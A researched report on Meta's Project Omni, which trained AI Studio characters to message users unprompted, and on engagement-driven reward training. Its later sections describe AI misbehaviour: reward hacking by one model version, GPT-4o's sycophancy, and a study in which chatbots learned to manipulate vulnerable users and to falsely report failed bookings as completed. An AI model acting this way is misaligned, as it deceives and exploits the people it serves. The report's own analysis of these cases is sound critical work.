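# Project Omni: how Meta trained chatbots to send users unprompted messages

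## Meta's AI characters and why the company wants users to return

Project Omni was a 2025 project to train the chatbots in Meta's apps to message people first, following up on earlier conversations. Business Insider reported on it that July from leaked guidelines for the contract workers who helped with the training, and Meta confirmed that it was testing such messages. The workers came through Alignerr, a data-labelling firm where the project was known as Omni, according to Engadget's *Meta is reportedly training its AI chatbots to send unprompted messages*.

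### AI Studio and its characters

The chatbots are AI characters, each with a set name, personality and instructions. People make them in AI Studio, a tool that requires no programming. Meta (2024) began offering AI Studio in the United States on 29 July 2024. Users could start from a template or from scratch, choose a name, tone, avatar and tagline, and then keep the character private, share it with friends and followers, or open it to anyone on Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and the web. Meta's launch post featured a chef's bot that gave tips on local dining customs, a photographer's bot that helped people find the right lens, a dog that gave affirmations, and "Sammy The Stress Ball", a character for getting through a bad day at work. The first two mainly provided information, but the dog and the stress ball were already meant to provide companionship.

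Meta pitched a second use to Instagram creators, people with an audience on the app. A creator could set up an AI "as an extension of themselves" to answer common direct messages and replies to stories. The creator chose which topics the bot should avoid, which links it should share and whom it should answer, and Meta labelled the responses as coming from an AI. These bots answered fans who had already written, whereas Project Omni was about follow-up messages, in which the chatbot writes again although the user has sent nothing new.

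A language model on its own retains nothing from one chat to the next. To follow up on an earlier conversation, the application around it must store the old text, or notes on it, and feed them back in when the next message is due. AI Studio characters have had this sort of memory since 2024, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. In *Meta apparently plans proactive AI chatbots that address users without request*, the German technology outlet heise online also treats the follow-ups in the test as evidence that the bots can retain information about users, at least from those conversations.

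Meta had also made its own characters, with less success. In September 2023, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, presented a set of chatbots played by celebrities and social media influencers. The company dropped them in 2024. *Meta Scraps Celebrity AI Chatbots That Fell Flat With Users* described this as the end of Meta's first high-profile venture into consumer AI. According to heise online, Meta ran 28 company-made bots for about a year and a half. They could chat and also post images on their own. Meta switched them off in early 2025 after a controversy over their behaviour. Some users had been unable to block the bots, which Meta attributed to a bug.

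The characters that users made have lasted longer, but on 10 August 2026 Meta announced that people could no longer create or edit AI characters in AI Studio, because the company was focusing on products built around Muse Spark, its newer model. Existing characters and chats stay active, and Meta is moving them to its latest model infrastructure.

### Post-training, and what a labelling contractor does

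A language model first learns from a very large body of general text. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying the Plaintiffs' Motion for Partial Summary Judgment* (2025), issued in a copyright case against Meta, the training program takes a piece of text, removes a word, has the model predict it, adjusts the model according to whether the prediction was right, and repeats this billions or trillions of times. The resulting model can continue almost any passage of writing. It has no settled manner, and can continue an argument as readily as calm one down.

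Post-training shapes how a model talks to people. Developers usually begin by having people write the replies a good chatbot should give in a range of conversations, then train the model on them until its own replies are similar. However, good examples take a long time to write, and they don't teach the model which of two passable replies is better.

Developers collect preference data by having the model produce two or more replies to the same conversation and asking a human rater to mark the best one. For example, a user might tell a film chatbot about a dull weekend. One reply recommends a comedy and the other asks what the user watched last. The rater picks one, then does the same for hundreds of other pairs.

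Those choices train a second model, the reward model, whose only job is to take a conversation and a reply and return a number. Training adjusts the numbers so that replies the raters preferred score higher than those they passed over. In the usual formula, if reply A has the score r(A) and reply B the score r(B), the probability that a rater prefers A is

1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean an even chance. A one-point lead corresponds to a chance of about 73%, and a two-point lead to about 88%. Only the difference between scores matters, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

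In the next round of training, the chatbot generates replies, the reward model scores them, and the training program adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely. Developers commonly add a penalty for straying too far from the starting model, since training for the score alone can lead to odd or repetitive text. The reward model replaces the raters at this stage and can score far more replies than people could read.

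The developer has to define "better", because the mathematics is the same whichever replies raters are told to prefer. The scores will tend to favor accurate replies if the developer tells raters to prefer those, or replies that make a user want to answer if the developer chooses that instead. A developer can also train the reward model on what users did next, without raters, as Meta later did with the ordinary replies of its AI characters.

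Labelling contractors supply these human judgements. Labelbox, which sells data and labelling services to AI developers, advertises workers with experience in "rating, evaluating, and labeling" the output of generative AI. It also runs Alignerr, which recruits people with master's degrees and doctorates, industry specialists, and language experts. Labelbox's documentation page *Alignerr* describes it as a data-labelling community "powered by Labelbox", which is ambiguous, but an Alignerr job advert for English-language trainers names Labelbox as the operator.

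Business Insider interviewed four contract workers whom Meta had hired through Alignerr and Outlier, a similar platform owned by Scale AI. According to Fortune (2025), the workers had reviewed users' conversations with Meta's chatbots and seen real names, phone numbers and email addresses. They said they found unredacted personal data more often on Meta's projects than on comparable work for other Silicon Valley clients. They were describing work on Meta's chatbots in general, so their accounts do not establish that anyone on Project Omni read real users' chats.

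### What Meta stands to gain

The most direct evidence of Meta's motive is a statement in the leaked guidelines that the project would provide value for users and "ultimately help to improve re-engagement and user retention". Engadget quoted the phrase from Business Insider's report. Retention is the share of users who come back to a product over time. Almost every consumer app tracks it, so the phrase alone does not show how much Meta expected to earn from a returning user.

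Reports on the project often filled that gap with Meta's forecast that generative AI would bring in between $460 billion and $1.4 trillion of revenue by 2035. TechCrunch's *Meta forecasted it would make $1.4T in revenue from generative AI* (2025) reported that figure along with a forecast of $2 billion to $3 billion for 2025. The forecasts come from *Kadrey v. Meta*, the copyright case in which thirteen authors sued over Meta's use of their books to train Llama, the family of language models on which AI Studio originally ran. Meta wanted to keep its revenue estimates sealed, but Judge Vince Chhabria refused in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Sealing Requests* (2025), and they became public on 30 April 2025.

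"By 2035" is easy to misread as "in 2035", and Engadget set the $1.4 trillion next to the figure for 2025 as if both were yearly sums. The *Plaintiffs' Summary Judgment Reply* (2025) refers to "total revenue by 2035", and the judge's later ruling also treats the larger range as a total over ten years. Spread evenly, that is $46 billion to $140 billion a year, which would still be a huge increase on 2025.

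It is harder to establish how much of the money Meta expected to come from chatbots. The ruling of the US District Court for the Northern District of California describes the ten-year sum both as revenue from generative AI and as revenue from Llama. TechCrunch noted that the papers never define a "generative AI product", and listed possible sources of revenue: fees from companies that host Llama, a paid service for developers, and possible advertising or subscriptions in Meta AI, the company's general-purpose assistant. Zuckerberg had written in July 2024 that selling access to Llama was not Meta's business model, but TechCrunch's *Meta has revenue sharing agreements with Llama AI model hosts, filing reveals* (2025) describes a court filing showing that Meta already took a share of the hosts' revenue. None of these sources gives a figure for AI characters. The timing does not clarify this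 either, because the authors' brief, as quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Meta forecasts AI will rake in $460B to $1.4 trillion in revenues* (2025), dates the estimate for 2025 to June 2024, a month before AI Studio opened to the public.

Meta's AI strategy has also changed since the forecast. In December 2025 Bloomberg's *Inside Meta's Tilt From Open Source Toward Make-Money AI Model* (2025) reported that Zuckerberg was turning the company towards a model that customers would pay to use. Muse Spark followed in April 2026 as a proprietary model, which Ars Technica's *Meta's Superintelligence Lab unveils its first public model, Muse Spark* (2026) described as a clean break with Llama. By August, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta was again promising models that anyone could download. There seems to be no public figure for what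 Meta earned from generative AI in 2025. The forecast is good evidence that Meta expected a great deal from AI as a whole, but weak evidence about why it wanted a film chatbot to send users unprompted messages.

Advertising is a more ordinary explanation, and probably a better one. Meta makes its money by showing ads to people who are using its apps, so a message that brings someone back to Instagram may bring in enough ad revenue to cover its cost, even if the chat carries no ads. This is heise online's reading, inferred from how Meta's business works, because Meta would not comment when asked whether the chatbots would carry ads or give sponsored answers.

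From 16 December 2025, Meta used people's conversations with Meta AI to help choose the ads they saw. A critic of the plan told Fortune in October 2025 that it "probably also adds to the financial incentives" for Meta to keep people talking to its chatbots. The reasoning is sound up to a point, since a longer conversation is worth more to Meta if it helps to choose ads. But Meta AI is the company's own assistant, a different product from the characters that users build in AI Studio, so the policy does not by itself show that Meta uses chats with those characters to choose ads. The policy also came months after the leaked guidelines, so it cannot explain why the project began.

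Zuckerberg has also offered a different kind of motive, that people have too few friends. In a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked him how to keep relationships with AI healthy. Zuckerberg replied that the average American has fewer than three friends and wants "meaningfully more", something like fifteen. He gave no source, but *Meta's A.I. Television*, a post on the blog Pixel Envy, matches the figure of fewer than three to a 2021 survey by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank in Washington.

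Zuckerberg was more careful in the transcript than in news coverage, which tended to shorten his remark to a plan to replace friends with chatbots. He himself raised the common worry that AI will take the place of in-person connection. He answered "probably not" and added that physical company is better in many ways when people can have it. He called the field "very early". The main social use he described was asking Meta AI how to approach a hard conversation with a girlfriend or a boss. But he expected the appeal to grow as the AI "starts to get to know you better and better". That May, on stage with the payments company Stripe, he said people would want a system that understands them "in the way that their feed algorithms do", Fortune reported in June 2025.

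Zuckerberg's view of how a company should judge such products is more revealing for Project Omni. He told Patel that when a designer thinks some use is bad but the user finds it valuable, the user is right most of the time. On that view, the fact that people come back is itself a reason to think the product is doing them good. Patel was not wholly persuaded, and doubted that people who use TikTok would say they are happy with the time they spend on it. The disagreement matters for follow-up messages because higher retention is good evidence that a message helped someone only if use and benefit go together. Zuckerberg did not discuss chatbots that write first in that exchange, so his remarks are evidence of his general outlook but not of his opinion of this feature.

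Character.AI and Replika, two companies known for companion chatbots, already let their bots start conversations. People open those apps to talk to a chatbot, whereas Meta's characters are on Instagram, Messenger and WhatsApp, where users also talk to friends and family. A follow-up from a character therefore competes with their messages for the user's attention.

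## What the leaked guidelines say and how Meta responded

The leaked guidelines included a sample follow-up message from an invented character, "The Maestro of Movie Magic". The character opened with "I hope you're having a harmonious day!", asked whether the user had found any new favourite soundtracks or composers, and offered suggestions for the next movie night. The full text appears in BusinessGhana's *Meta has found another way to keep you engaged*, a repost of TechCrunch's report on the project.

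The Maestro's message contains no details from an earlier chat, so the character could have sent it to anyone who had ever talked to it about films. The rules allowed this, because a character could either refer to a past conversation or ask a question on the same topic, according to The Decoder's *Meta tests chatbots with proactive messaging to boost retention*. Referring to a past conversation would feel more personal. For example, if a user had mentioned plans to see a film with their father, the character could ask how it went. The Decoder reports that Meta designed the bots to pick up details like this from earlier chats.

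A shorter version is also in circulation, in which the bot hopes the user "had a pleasant day" and asks about soundtracks. SiliconANGLE's *Meta is developing chatbots that will send unsolicited messages to users* (2025) attributes it to a bot that helps people discover music. It is probably the Maestro's message, reworded when one outlet retold another's story, rather than a second sample.

The guidelines also required follow-ups to suit the character's personality and the earlier conversation, keep a positive tone, and avoid controversial or sensitive topics unless the user had brought them up. Engadget lists these rules right after a Meta spokesperson's remarks, so it is hard to tell whether they come from the guidelines or the spokesperson, but The Decoder attributes the rule on topics to the training materials. The Decoder describes it as a ban on "controversial or emotional" topics,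 which is much broader because it would cover personal matters that aren't controversial, such as an argument with a sister.

The exception for topics that users raise themselves could matter more than the rule. If someone tells a character about their divorce on Monday, the character may bring it up again on Thursday, but must do so in a positive tone. Some people would welcome that and others would hate it. The press accounts of the guidelines mention no rule on how long after a user raises a topic the character may return to it, or on what it should do if the earlier conversation ended badly.

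### How the contract workers judged the messages

Alignerr's freelancers worked in SRT, an internal Meta tool whose initials the press reports do not explain. They used it to simulate follow-up messages and check that each one was relevant and friendly and followed the rules.

A set of labelling instructions in a Google document headed *Project Omni* describes this kind of work in much more detail. The document has no date or author, and it doesn't mention Meta, Alignerr or follow-up messages. The evidence connecting it to Meta's project is the shared name and the task, which is to rate the replies of an "AI Character" with a set personality. It is probably a guide to another part of the same project, in which workers rated ordinary replies.

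The worker reads a description of the character, then plays the user. At least one of the worker's messages must fall within the character's expertise and two must fall outside it. Two must be "adversarial", meaning deliberately tricky or odd, though one message can count in several categories. The worker may also raise a personal problem. The guidelines' examples include a fight with a friend, nerves before an exam and a manager who keeps undermining the user.

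Two models answer each message, and the worker compares the answers on a scale from "much better" to "almost a tie", or marks both as bad. The guidelines define a reply as better if the worker "would enjoy continuing the conversation" with it. A separate list of good features includes being interesting and engaging the user.

Language quality comes first, however. The worker grades each reply from 1 to 3 on points such as grammar, presentation and fluency, and a reply that gets a 1 on any of the main points cannot win, however engaging it is. Workers also flag replies that refuse a harmless request, lecture the user or give stock advice. In one example, a user is nervous about a job interview, and a character imitating Vladimir Putin tells them to trust in their abilities and that "glasnost is key". Despite the imitation, the advice is generic, and the Maestro's message has much the same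 fault. At some points the worker also has to write a new reply, which would give a developer an example to train on as well as a preference.

If Meta used these labels in the usual way, it would have trained a reward model on them to give high scores to replies that people enjoy answering. Those scores wouldn't directly measure retention, because a worker paid to play a user can judge whether a reply invites an answer but can't know whether a real user would open the app again three days later. Meta would need data on real users to find that out.

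### The limits Meta described

According to TechCrunch, a character in the test could send a follow-up only if the user had started the conversation and sent the character at least five messages within 14 days. If the user did not respond to the first follow-up, the character would not send another.

Several outlets did not clearly separate these limits from the contents of the leaked documents. SiliconANGLE wrote that "the guidelines stipulate" the five messages and the single attempt. Engadget attributed the promises that the user must write first and that a character will not keep messaging a user who doesn't reply to a Meta spokesperson speaking to Business Insider. TechCrunch also attributed the second promise to Meta. Their attribution is more plausible, because contract workers judging the wording of a follow-up would have little use for the limits. They don't need to know how many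 messages the user sent last week, and it would be more natural to enforce such a limit in the software that sends the messages.

The limits come from a spokesperson's statement, so they show what Meta was willing to promise in July 2025 about a test it could change at any time. If the guidelines had included them, that would show Meta had settled on them before any reporter asked.

A hypothetical example shows how the limits would work. Ana opens a chat with a film character on day 1 and sends two messages. The character can't follow up yet, because she has sent fewer than five. On day 4 she sends three more, so the character may now message her unprompted. On day 6 it asks whether she has found any new soundtracks. If Ana doesn't reply, the character sends nothing more.

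If Ana answers the follow-up with three messages, it is much less clear whether the character can write to her again later. According to TechCrunch, the 14 days start when the user begins the conversation, so the character would have to stop on day 15 unless Ana's answer counts as starting a new conversation. SiliconANGLE instead counts messages from the last 14 days. By that count, Ana would still have six recent messages on day 17, three from day 4 and three from day 6, and the character could write again. Each time Ana answered a follow-up, her messages could then allow the character to send another.

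Meta's statement covers users who don't reply, but nothing it told reporters covers a user who replies "please stop". Meta also didn't say whether a user's silence would still count if they opened a new chat with the same character two months later. The five-message minimum seems to apply to each character separately, so someone who had tried four characters could hear from all four on the same day. The minimum is also low, since people can easily send five messages in a few minutes while working out what a character does.

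In its reported comments, Meta did not mention a setting that turns follow-ups off. Instagram told users on a help page that they could mute any future messages from an AI. That would have helped, but muting usually silences the alert and leaves the message in the inbox, and users have to mute each chat separately. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, told SiliconANGLE that the messages' success would depend on their "quality, frequency and relevancy". Meta's limits firmly cap frequency only for users who don't answer.

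### Meta's answers on safety, age and money

Meta's spokesperson told TechCrunch that follow-ups let people keep "exploring topics of interest" and have "more meaningful conversations" with the AIs. TechCrunch asked how Meta would avoid a case like the one facing Character.AI, in which a lawsuit alleged that one of the company's bots had played a role in the death of a 14-year-old boy. The spokesperson pointed to a series of disclaimers, including one that an AI's response "may be inaccurate or inappropriate" and another that the AIs are not licensed professionals and that users should not rely on them for medical, psychological or other professional advice.

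The first of these is a standard notice for Meta's AI products and was not written with follow-ups in mind. The same sentence appears in Meta's *Turn off or retake setup photos for AI images of you*, a help page about deleting selfies. The notice addresses the risk that people will believe something false or act on bad advice. Follow-ups carry a different risk, that people will come to depend on a character that keeps messaging them and find it hard to leave its messages unanswered, even if they know it is not a therapist.

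A journalist's test of other AI Studio bots also suggests that their safety depended on more than notices. 404 Media's *Instagram is blocking minors from accessing chatbot platform AI Studio* describes how the reporter typed statements such as "I have a gun" to conspiracy-themed characters. The characters gave the number of a suicide hotline but urged the reporter to keep talking to them before calling it. They were replying to a user who had just written, so the test doesn't show how the unprompted follow-ups behaved, but it does show the sort of conversation that a follow-up might resume. Meta's spokesperson declined to tell 404 Media whether anyone moderated such chats or whether they were confidential.

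TechCrunch also asked whether Meta set an age limit for its chatbots. Its reporter did a quick search and found none for Meta AI. This is compatible with 404 Media's report, which described a block on minors using AI Studio through Instagram.

Meta declined to say how it planned to make money from the chatbots or whether its long-term plans for AI companions involved Horizon, its social virtual-reality game.

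### What contract workers could see

A follow-up that draws on past chats works better when the system has more information about the user, so it matters who else sees that information. Business Insider reported on Meta's contract workers again on 6 August 2025. The OECD's *Meta AI Chatbot Training Exposes User Data to Contractors* (2025) lists the article under the headline "Meta contractors say they read intimate chats with its AI".

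In *AI Contractors at Meta Could See Users’ Personal Data, Including Selfies*, Shibu (2025) reports that one of the four workers interviewed, who went through thousands of chats a week, said that more than half contained personal information. Two others had seen selfies that users in the United States and India had sent to the chatbot. The Hans India's *Meta Contractors Accessed Private AI Chats Containing Personal Data* gives one worker's estimate as nearly 70%, which may be a more exact version of "more than half". Either way, the figure is one person's impression, and Meta may have picked those chats for review because they were unusual, so it can't be applied to all chats with Meta's chatbots.

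One sexually explicit chat contained enough detail for a journalist to find the user's real Facebook profile within minutes. Removing names and phone numbers might not have prevented this, because a job title, a town and a hobby can be enough to identify someone.

Users typed some of the personal information that workers saw, although Meta's privacy policy warns them against doing so. Meta supplied the rest, placing details such as names, locations and hobbies beside the chat histories. The Hans India reports that Business Insider saw documents confirming this, and that the details were meant to help the AI give more personal and engaging responses.

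Meta gave its fullest reply to Smith (2025), in *Meta contractors say they can see Facebook users sharing private information*. A spokesperson said that the company has strict policies on access to personal data, limits what contractors see, and instructs them how to handle any personal information. But the spokesperson added that on "projects focused on AI personalization" contractors may see "certain personal information", in line with Meta's published privacy policies and AI terms. Meta thereby conceded much of what the workers had described. The remaining disagreement is over how much they saw, and whether users who had technically agreed to the practice knew about it. Smith also points out that the practice is older than chatbots, since contractors for Apple and Amazon had listened to recordings from Siri and Alexa years earlier.

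It is unclear how much of this applies to Omni. The Hans India names two Meta projects. It describes Omni as an effort to increase engagement in AI Studio, and PQPE as one that encouraged the AI to tailor responses to a user's earlier conversations or social media profile. PQPE fits Meta's phrase about personalisation more closely, and may be where workers saw names and hobbies beside the chats. The article does not link the workers' figures to either project.

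The labelling instructions headed *Project Omni*, however, describe simulated chats, in which a worker would see no real user's messages. If both of the models' replies contain personal data, such as an email address or phone number, the worker rejects the task. If only one does, the worker prefers the other, provided it is not bad. This rule covers only what the models write, so it would not hide a real user's messages from a worker. The simplest explanation for the conflicting accounts is that Omni involved several kinds of task, some with simulated chats and some with real ones, but no public document confirms this.

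### What became of the follow-ups

Meta declined to tell Business Insider which features in the guidelines were already available to the public. The Decoder understood that some were in early testing and that Meta was trialling others internally. Meta seems to have made no later announcement that it had released follow-ups to everyone, changed the limits or dropped the idea.

The characters have since become less widely available, first for teenagers. In October 2025, Meta said in *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens* (2025) that it would let parents switch off their children's one-on-one chats with AI characters. Three months later, it said it would cut off teenagers' access altogether until an updated version was ready. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Meta pauses teen access to AI characters* (2026) reported that this covered anyone who had given a minor's birthday, as well as people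 who claimed to be adults but whom Meta's age-prediction technology judged to be teenagers. The announcement came a week before Meta was due to stand trial in Los Angeles over harm to children from its apps. Meta's help page *Parents and guardians can see insights about what their teens ask* also says that teenagers can use only Meta AI.

None of these announcements was about follow-ups, but the pause should have stopped them for most teenagers, since there would be no conversations to follow up. The age check will miss some teenagers. Meta closed AI Studio to new characters in August 2026, but the ones it kept running could in principle still send follow-ups to adults. However, because of the move to newer models, those characters may no longer use the model that Omni's workers helped to train.

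The guidelines are strong evidence of what Meta wanted follow-ups to achieve and what it considered a good one, but they don't show whether the messages reached the public, how many people received them or whether those people came back. The best sign that some did go out is Scribe Wilcox's *How Dr. Strange entered my DMs*, a student newspaper column that seems to predate the leak. Wilcox describes months of pestering Instagram's AI characters to see whether they would break their own rules. By the end, Wilcox's inbox was full of abandoned bots, and Dr. Strange and Bob Esponja, the Spanish-language SpongeBob, were still sending "follow-ups". The account is half a joke and covers only one person's inbox, so it doesn't show how many others received them.

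## How Meta trained its AI characters on measures of engagement

Meta has published far more about how it trained its characters' ordinary replies than about the follow-ups. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company took its Llama 3.1 model through 15 versions to make AI Studio characters more engaging. The paper is about replies to a user who has just written. Neither its main text nor its appendices mention follow-up messages, so its results can't show whether those messages brought anyone back. It does show what Meta was measuring on these characters in the months before the leak, and how it tried to raise those measures.

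*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier, simpler version of this idea, tried at Chai Research, which runs a platform for social chatbots. The researchers trained a reward model on labels drawn automatically from users' behaviour, then used it to discard low-scoring replies before anyone saw them. In A/B tests on groups of 10,000 new daily users, conversations became up to 70% longer and retention rose by more than 30%. Meta's process relies mainly on human annotators instead.

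### One round of training

Each round starts with chats from the model already in use. Meta first filters them for safety and privacy. It says that no identifying information reaches annotators, but this seems to conflict with what its contract workers described. A program then removes near-duplicate chats and adjusts the mix. For example, at least 10% of the sample must be opening exchanges, and no single character may supply more than 3%.

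Annotators see the character's description, the conversation so far and two possible replies, and pick the more engaging reply. Some read finished chats, and others talk to the character themselves, as the *Project Omni* instructions also required. They also flag stock phrases and refusals of harmless requests, and rewrite poor replies. Meta filters out pairs whose replies differ too much in length or number of emojis, so that the reward model doesn't just learn that people pick the longer reply.

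The annotators' choices train a reward model with the usual formula for turning scores into probabilities, known as Bradley–Terry. Meta's main version is "pointwise", meaning that it scores each reply separately. Training tries to make this quantity, the loss, as small as possible:

loss = −ln( 1 / (1 + e^−(r(chosen) − r(rejected))) )

Suppose an annotator chose reply A over reply B, and the model scores A at 2 and B at 1. The model then gives A a 73% chance of being chosen, and the loss is 0.31. If the scores were reversed, A's chance would be 27% and the loss 1.31. Training would then raise A's score and lower B's by more than in the first case, because the model favored the reply the annotator rejected.

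The finished reward model predicted annotators' choices only roughly. By the end of 2024 it agreed with them on about 75% of pairs from finished chats and 65% of pairs from live ones, compared with 50% for guessing. Annotators disagree with one another about what is engaging. In an experiment with three annotators per pair, a trained model matched about 71% of the choices on which all three agreed, but only about 60% when Meta picked one annotator's answer at random.

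Meta then uses the scores to train the chatbot. In rejection sampling, a model writes several replies to each sampled chat, and Meta keeps the highest-scoring one if it clears a set threshold. Supervised fine-tuning trains Llama 3.1 to imitate those replies, along with safety examples and more general material. A short stage of direct preference optimisation (DPO) follows, in which the chatbot learns directly from pairs of better and worse replies, without a reward model. Meta uses DPO to patch urgent safety and style problems.

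The last stage is online reinforcement learning, in which the reward model scores the chatbot's new replies to unfinished chats. Meta settled on a form of GRPO, a method that compares several replies to the same chat. Meta wanted to train on chats its model handled badly, and at first looked for those with low average scores. But long conversations scored low regardless of quality, and the sample ended up with four times too many role-play and romantic chats. Meta now looks for chats where the scores vary most between replies.

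All of this training improves one reply at a time, without simulating how the rest of the conversation might go or whether the user will open the app the next day. Meta measures those outcomes in an A/B test. Typically, 10% of traffic gets the new model, another 10% keeps the old one, and Meta compares the two groups over seven days.

### What breadth and depth measure

The tests have two main measures. Engagement breadth is the average share of periods in the test window in which a user was active:

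breadth = average over all users of (periods active / periods in the window)

Engagement depth leaves out everyone who did nothing:

depth = total activity / number of users active at least once

Nie and colleagues do not explicitly define activity, but they mention daily participation and "total sends" in their appendix, so the periods are probably days and depth is probably the number of messages sent.

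A hypothetical test of follow-ups on 100 users over seven days shows how breadth can rise while depth falls. Without follow-ups, 20 users are active on one day each and send 10 messages each. With follow-ups, those 20 do the same, and 5 more come back for one day and send 2 messages each. Breadth rises by 25%, from 20/700 to 25/700. Depth falls from 200/20 = 10 messages to 210/25 = 8.4 because the average now includes the five who sent only 2 messages, although nobody sent fewer than before. An update that drove those five away again would return depth to 10, which would look like an improvement if depth were the only measure.

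Neither figure measures whether anyone is better off. The numbers would be the same whether the five were pleased to hear from the character or used their two messages to tell it to leave them alone. Longer chats aren't reliable evidence of benefit either. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that, in the logs it studied, conversations went on more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest as after one without it. They also went on longer after a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities or sentience.

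### What the A/B tests found

Meta deployed eight versions after AI Studio's public launch. The table shows the change in breadth and depth for each version compared with the model it was due to replace. The win rate is the share of cases in which the pointwise reward model scored the new version's reply higher than the old one's. It is listed first for users' chats and then for chats from Meta's internal testing. An asterisk marks a change that is statistically significant at the 95% level.

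| Version | Release | Breadth | Depth | Win rate, users' chats | Win rate, internal chats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V8 | Aug 2024 | −0.38% | +3.5% | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| V9 | Sep 2024 | +1.73%* | +1.4% | 53.6% | 59.4% |
| V10 | Sep 2024 | +2.09%* | +3.8%* | 63.7% | 65.8% |
| V11 | Oct 2024 | +4.47%* | +18.2%* | 66.5% | 63.7% |
| V12 | Nov 2024 | +0.05% | −2.9%* | 70.7% | 43.7% |
| V13 | Jan 2025 | +2.12%* | +19.4%* | 58.8% | 57.3% |
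| V14 | Feb 2025 | +8.8%* | +11.2%* | 68.1% | 57.3% |
| V15 | Mar 2025 | +0.41% | +5.0%* | 55.7% | 50.3% |

The paper's main claim is that seven of the eight models improved engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth. Its results show that six models improved on both measures, not the seven stated in its introduction. V8 gained depth but lost a little breadth, and V12 gained breadth but lost depth. Four of the six had statistically significant increases in both. V14 had the largest increase in breadth and V13 the largest in depth.

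This is still good evidence that Meta could make its characters more engaging, because the company assigned users at random and several of the gains are far too large to be noise. In smaller tests, training on chats from the latest model instead of older ones also raised depth by 10.6% and breadth by 1.6%, and switching from an online form of DPO to GRPO raised breadth by 1.52%.

Some of the improvement came from pictures rather than better conversation. V9 let users ask a character for pictures, which by itself raised breadth by 1.7% over a text-only version. V10's characters could also send pictures that users hadn't requested. This is the closest the paper comes to unprompted behaviour, but the pictures still arrived during an ongoing chat. A week is also too short to distinguish a lasting habit from curiosity about a character that has suddenly started sending pictures.

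### Why V12 failed

V12 won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on users' chats, the highest rate of any version, but real users sent fewer messages. This is reward hacking, in which a model scores well on the measure used in training without doing what the measure was meant to capture. Meta attributes this to training having pushed V12 towards kinds of reply that the reward model had learned too little about to score reliably.

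V12's win rate of only 43.7% on internal chats was the warning. Meta now treats a wide gap between the two win rates as a danger sign. It also aims for a win rate of about 60% and tries to stay below 65%. The paper says later versions kept to these limits, but V14 reached 68.1% on users' chats and produced the biggest rise in breadth. V11 had also passed 65% and done very well. The gap is probably the more useful signal, since it was 27 points for V12, 11 for V14 and only 3 for V11.

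Fixing the reward model doesn't always fix the chatbot either. In one experiment Meta removed all emojis from the reward model's input, so it could no longer reward them. The average number of emojis still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the chatbot was copying the style of earlier messages in the chat.

Meta caught the problem with V12 because engagement fell. A model that learned to raise engagement in ways that were bad for its users would look like a success in the same A/B test.

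### Why Meta kept predicted reactions out of reinforcement learning

Meta also trained smaller models to predict how likely a user was to react to a reply in particular ways, such as writing again within ten minutes or giving a thumbs-up, a thumbs-down or a "love" emoji. Nie and colleagues concluded that these predictions were unsuitable as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, although they seem a more direct way to increase engagement than paying annotators, since they use the behaviour of the people Meta wants to keep.

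The main problem was when people press the button. They tend to give a thumbs-up at the end of a chat, when the character is thanking them or wishing them good night, so the predictor learned to favour flattery. They also tend to leave clarifying questions unrated and reward the final answer, so the predictor learned to prefer long-winded answers to asking what the user meant. The ratio of positive to negative reactions also differs between types of chat, such as romantic role-play and requests for pictures, so the predictor could score well by recognising the type of chat and ignoring the quality of the reply.

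Meta compares the flattery problem to a failure at OpenAI. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main ChatGPT model, with changes that included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model became sycophantic, validating doubts and encouraging impulsive actions. OpenAI wrote in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that it believed the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A/B tests had looked good. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI launched the update and began to withdraw it within days.

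Meta kept two of its predictors, for continued chats and for thumbs-ups, and used them as extra scores when ranking candidate replies for rejection sampling. In rejection sampling, a predictor only affects which already written replies are selected. In reinforcement learning, the chatbot would keep moving towards replies that the predictor scored highly, even when those scores were wrong. The chatbot still picks up some of the predictor's bias through rejection sampling, because it then learns to imitate the selected replies. The paper gives V12's failure as another reason for using the predictors this way, which suggests that V12 may have trained directly on predicted reactions, though it doesn't say so.

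Evidence from Anthropic supports the caution about thumbs-ups. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found that users of Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, gave more thumbs-ups than average to conversations that risked distorting their beliefs, or making decisions for them that depended on their own values. When the researchers used one of Anthropic's preference-trained reward models to pick replies to 360 test prompts, replies with these risks became neither much more nor much less common. That counts in favour of a trained reward model over raw ratings. However, Anthropic had trained its model to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies, whereas Meta's annotators ranked replies by how engaging they were.

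### The risk of learning to manipulate users

The more serious objection is that training for approval can reward manipulation, which will work on the people who are easiest to sway. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with a small Llama 3 model that had already had safety training and put it in four situations: a therapy-like chat, a booking service whose tool kept failing, requests for advice about trying something harmful, and political questions. Other language models played the users and rated the replies. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, then repeated the process with the new version.

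Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence, and the booking chatbot told people that failed bookings had gone through. In those runs every simulated user could be won over by bad replies. The researchers then reduced the share of such users in the therapy setting to 2%. The chatbot learned to spot them from cues in their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice.

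Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between that chatbot and the original. An A/B test could easily miss the problem too, because what happens to one in fifty users has little effect on the average.

Mixing safety examples into the training data, even up to 75% of it, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting, though it improved the chatbot's scores on the standard tests. Having another model veto harmful conversations before training worked somewhat better, but the booking chatbot went from lying about failed bookings to talking users out of booking.

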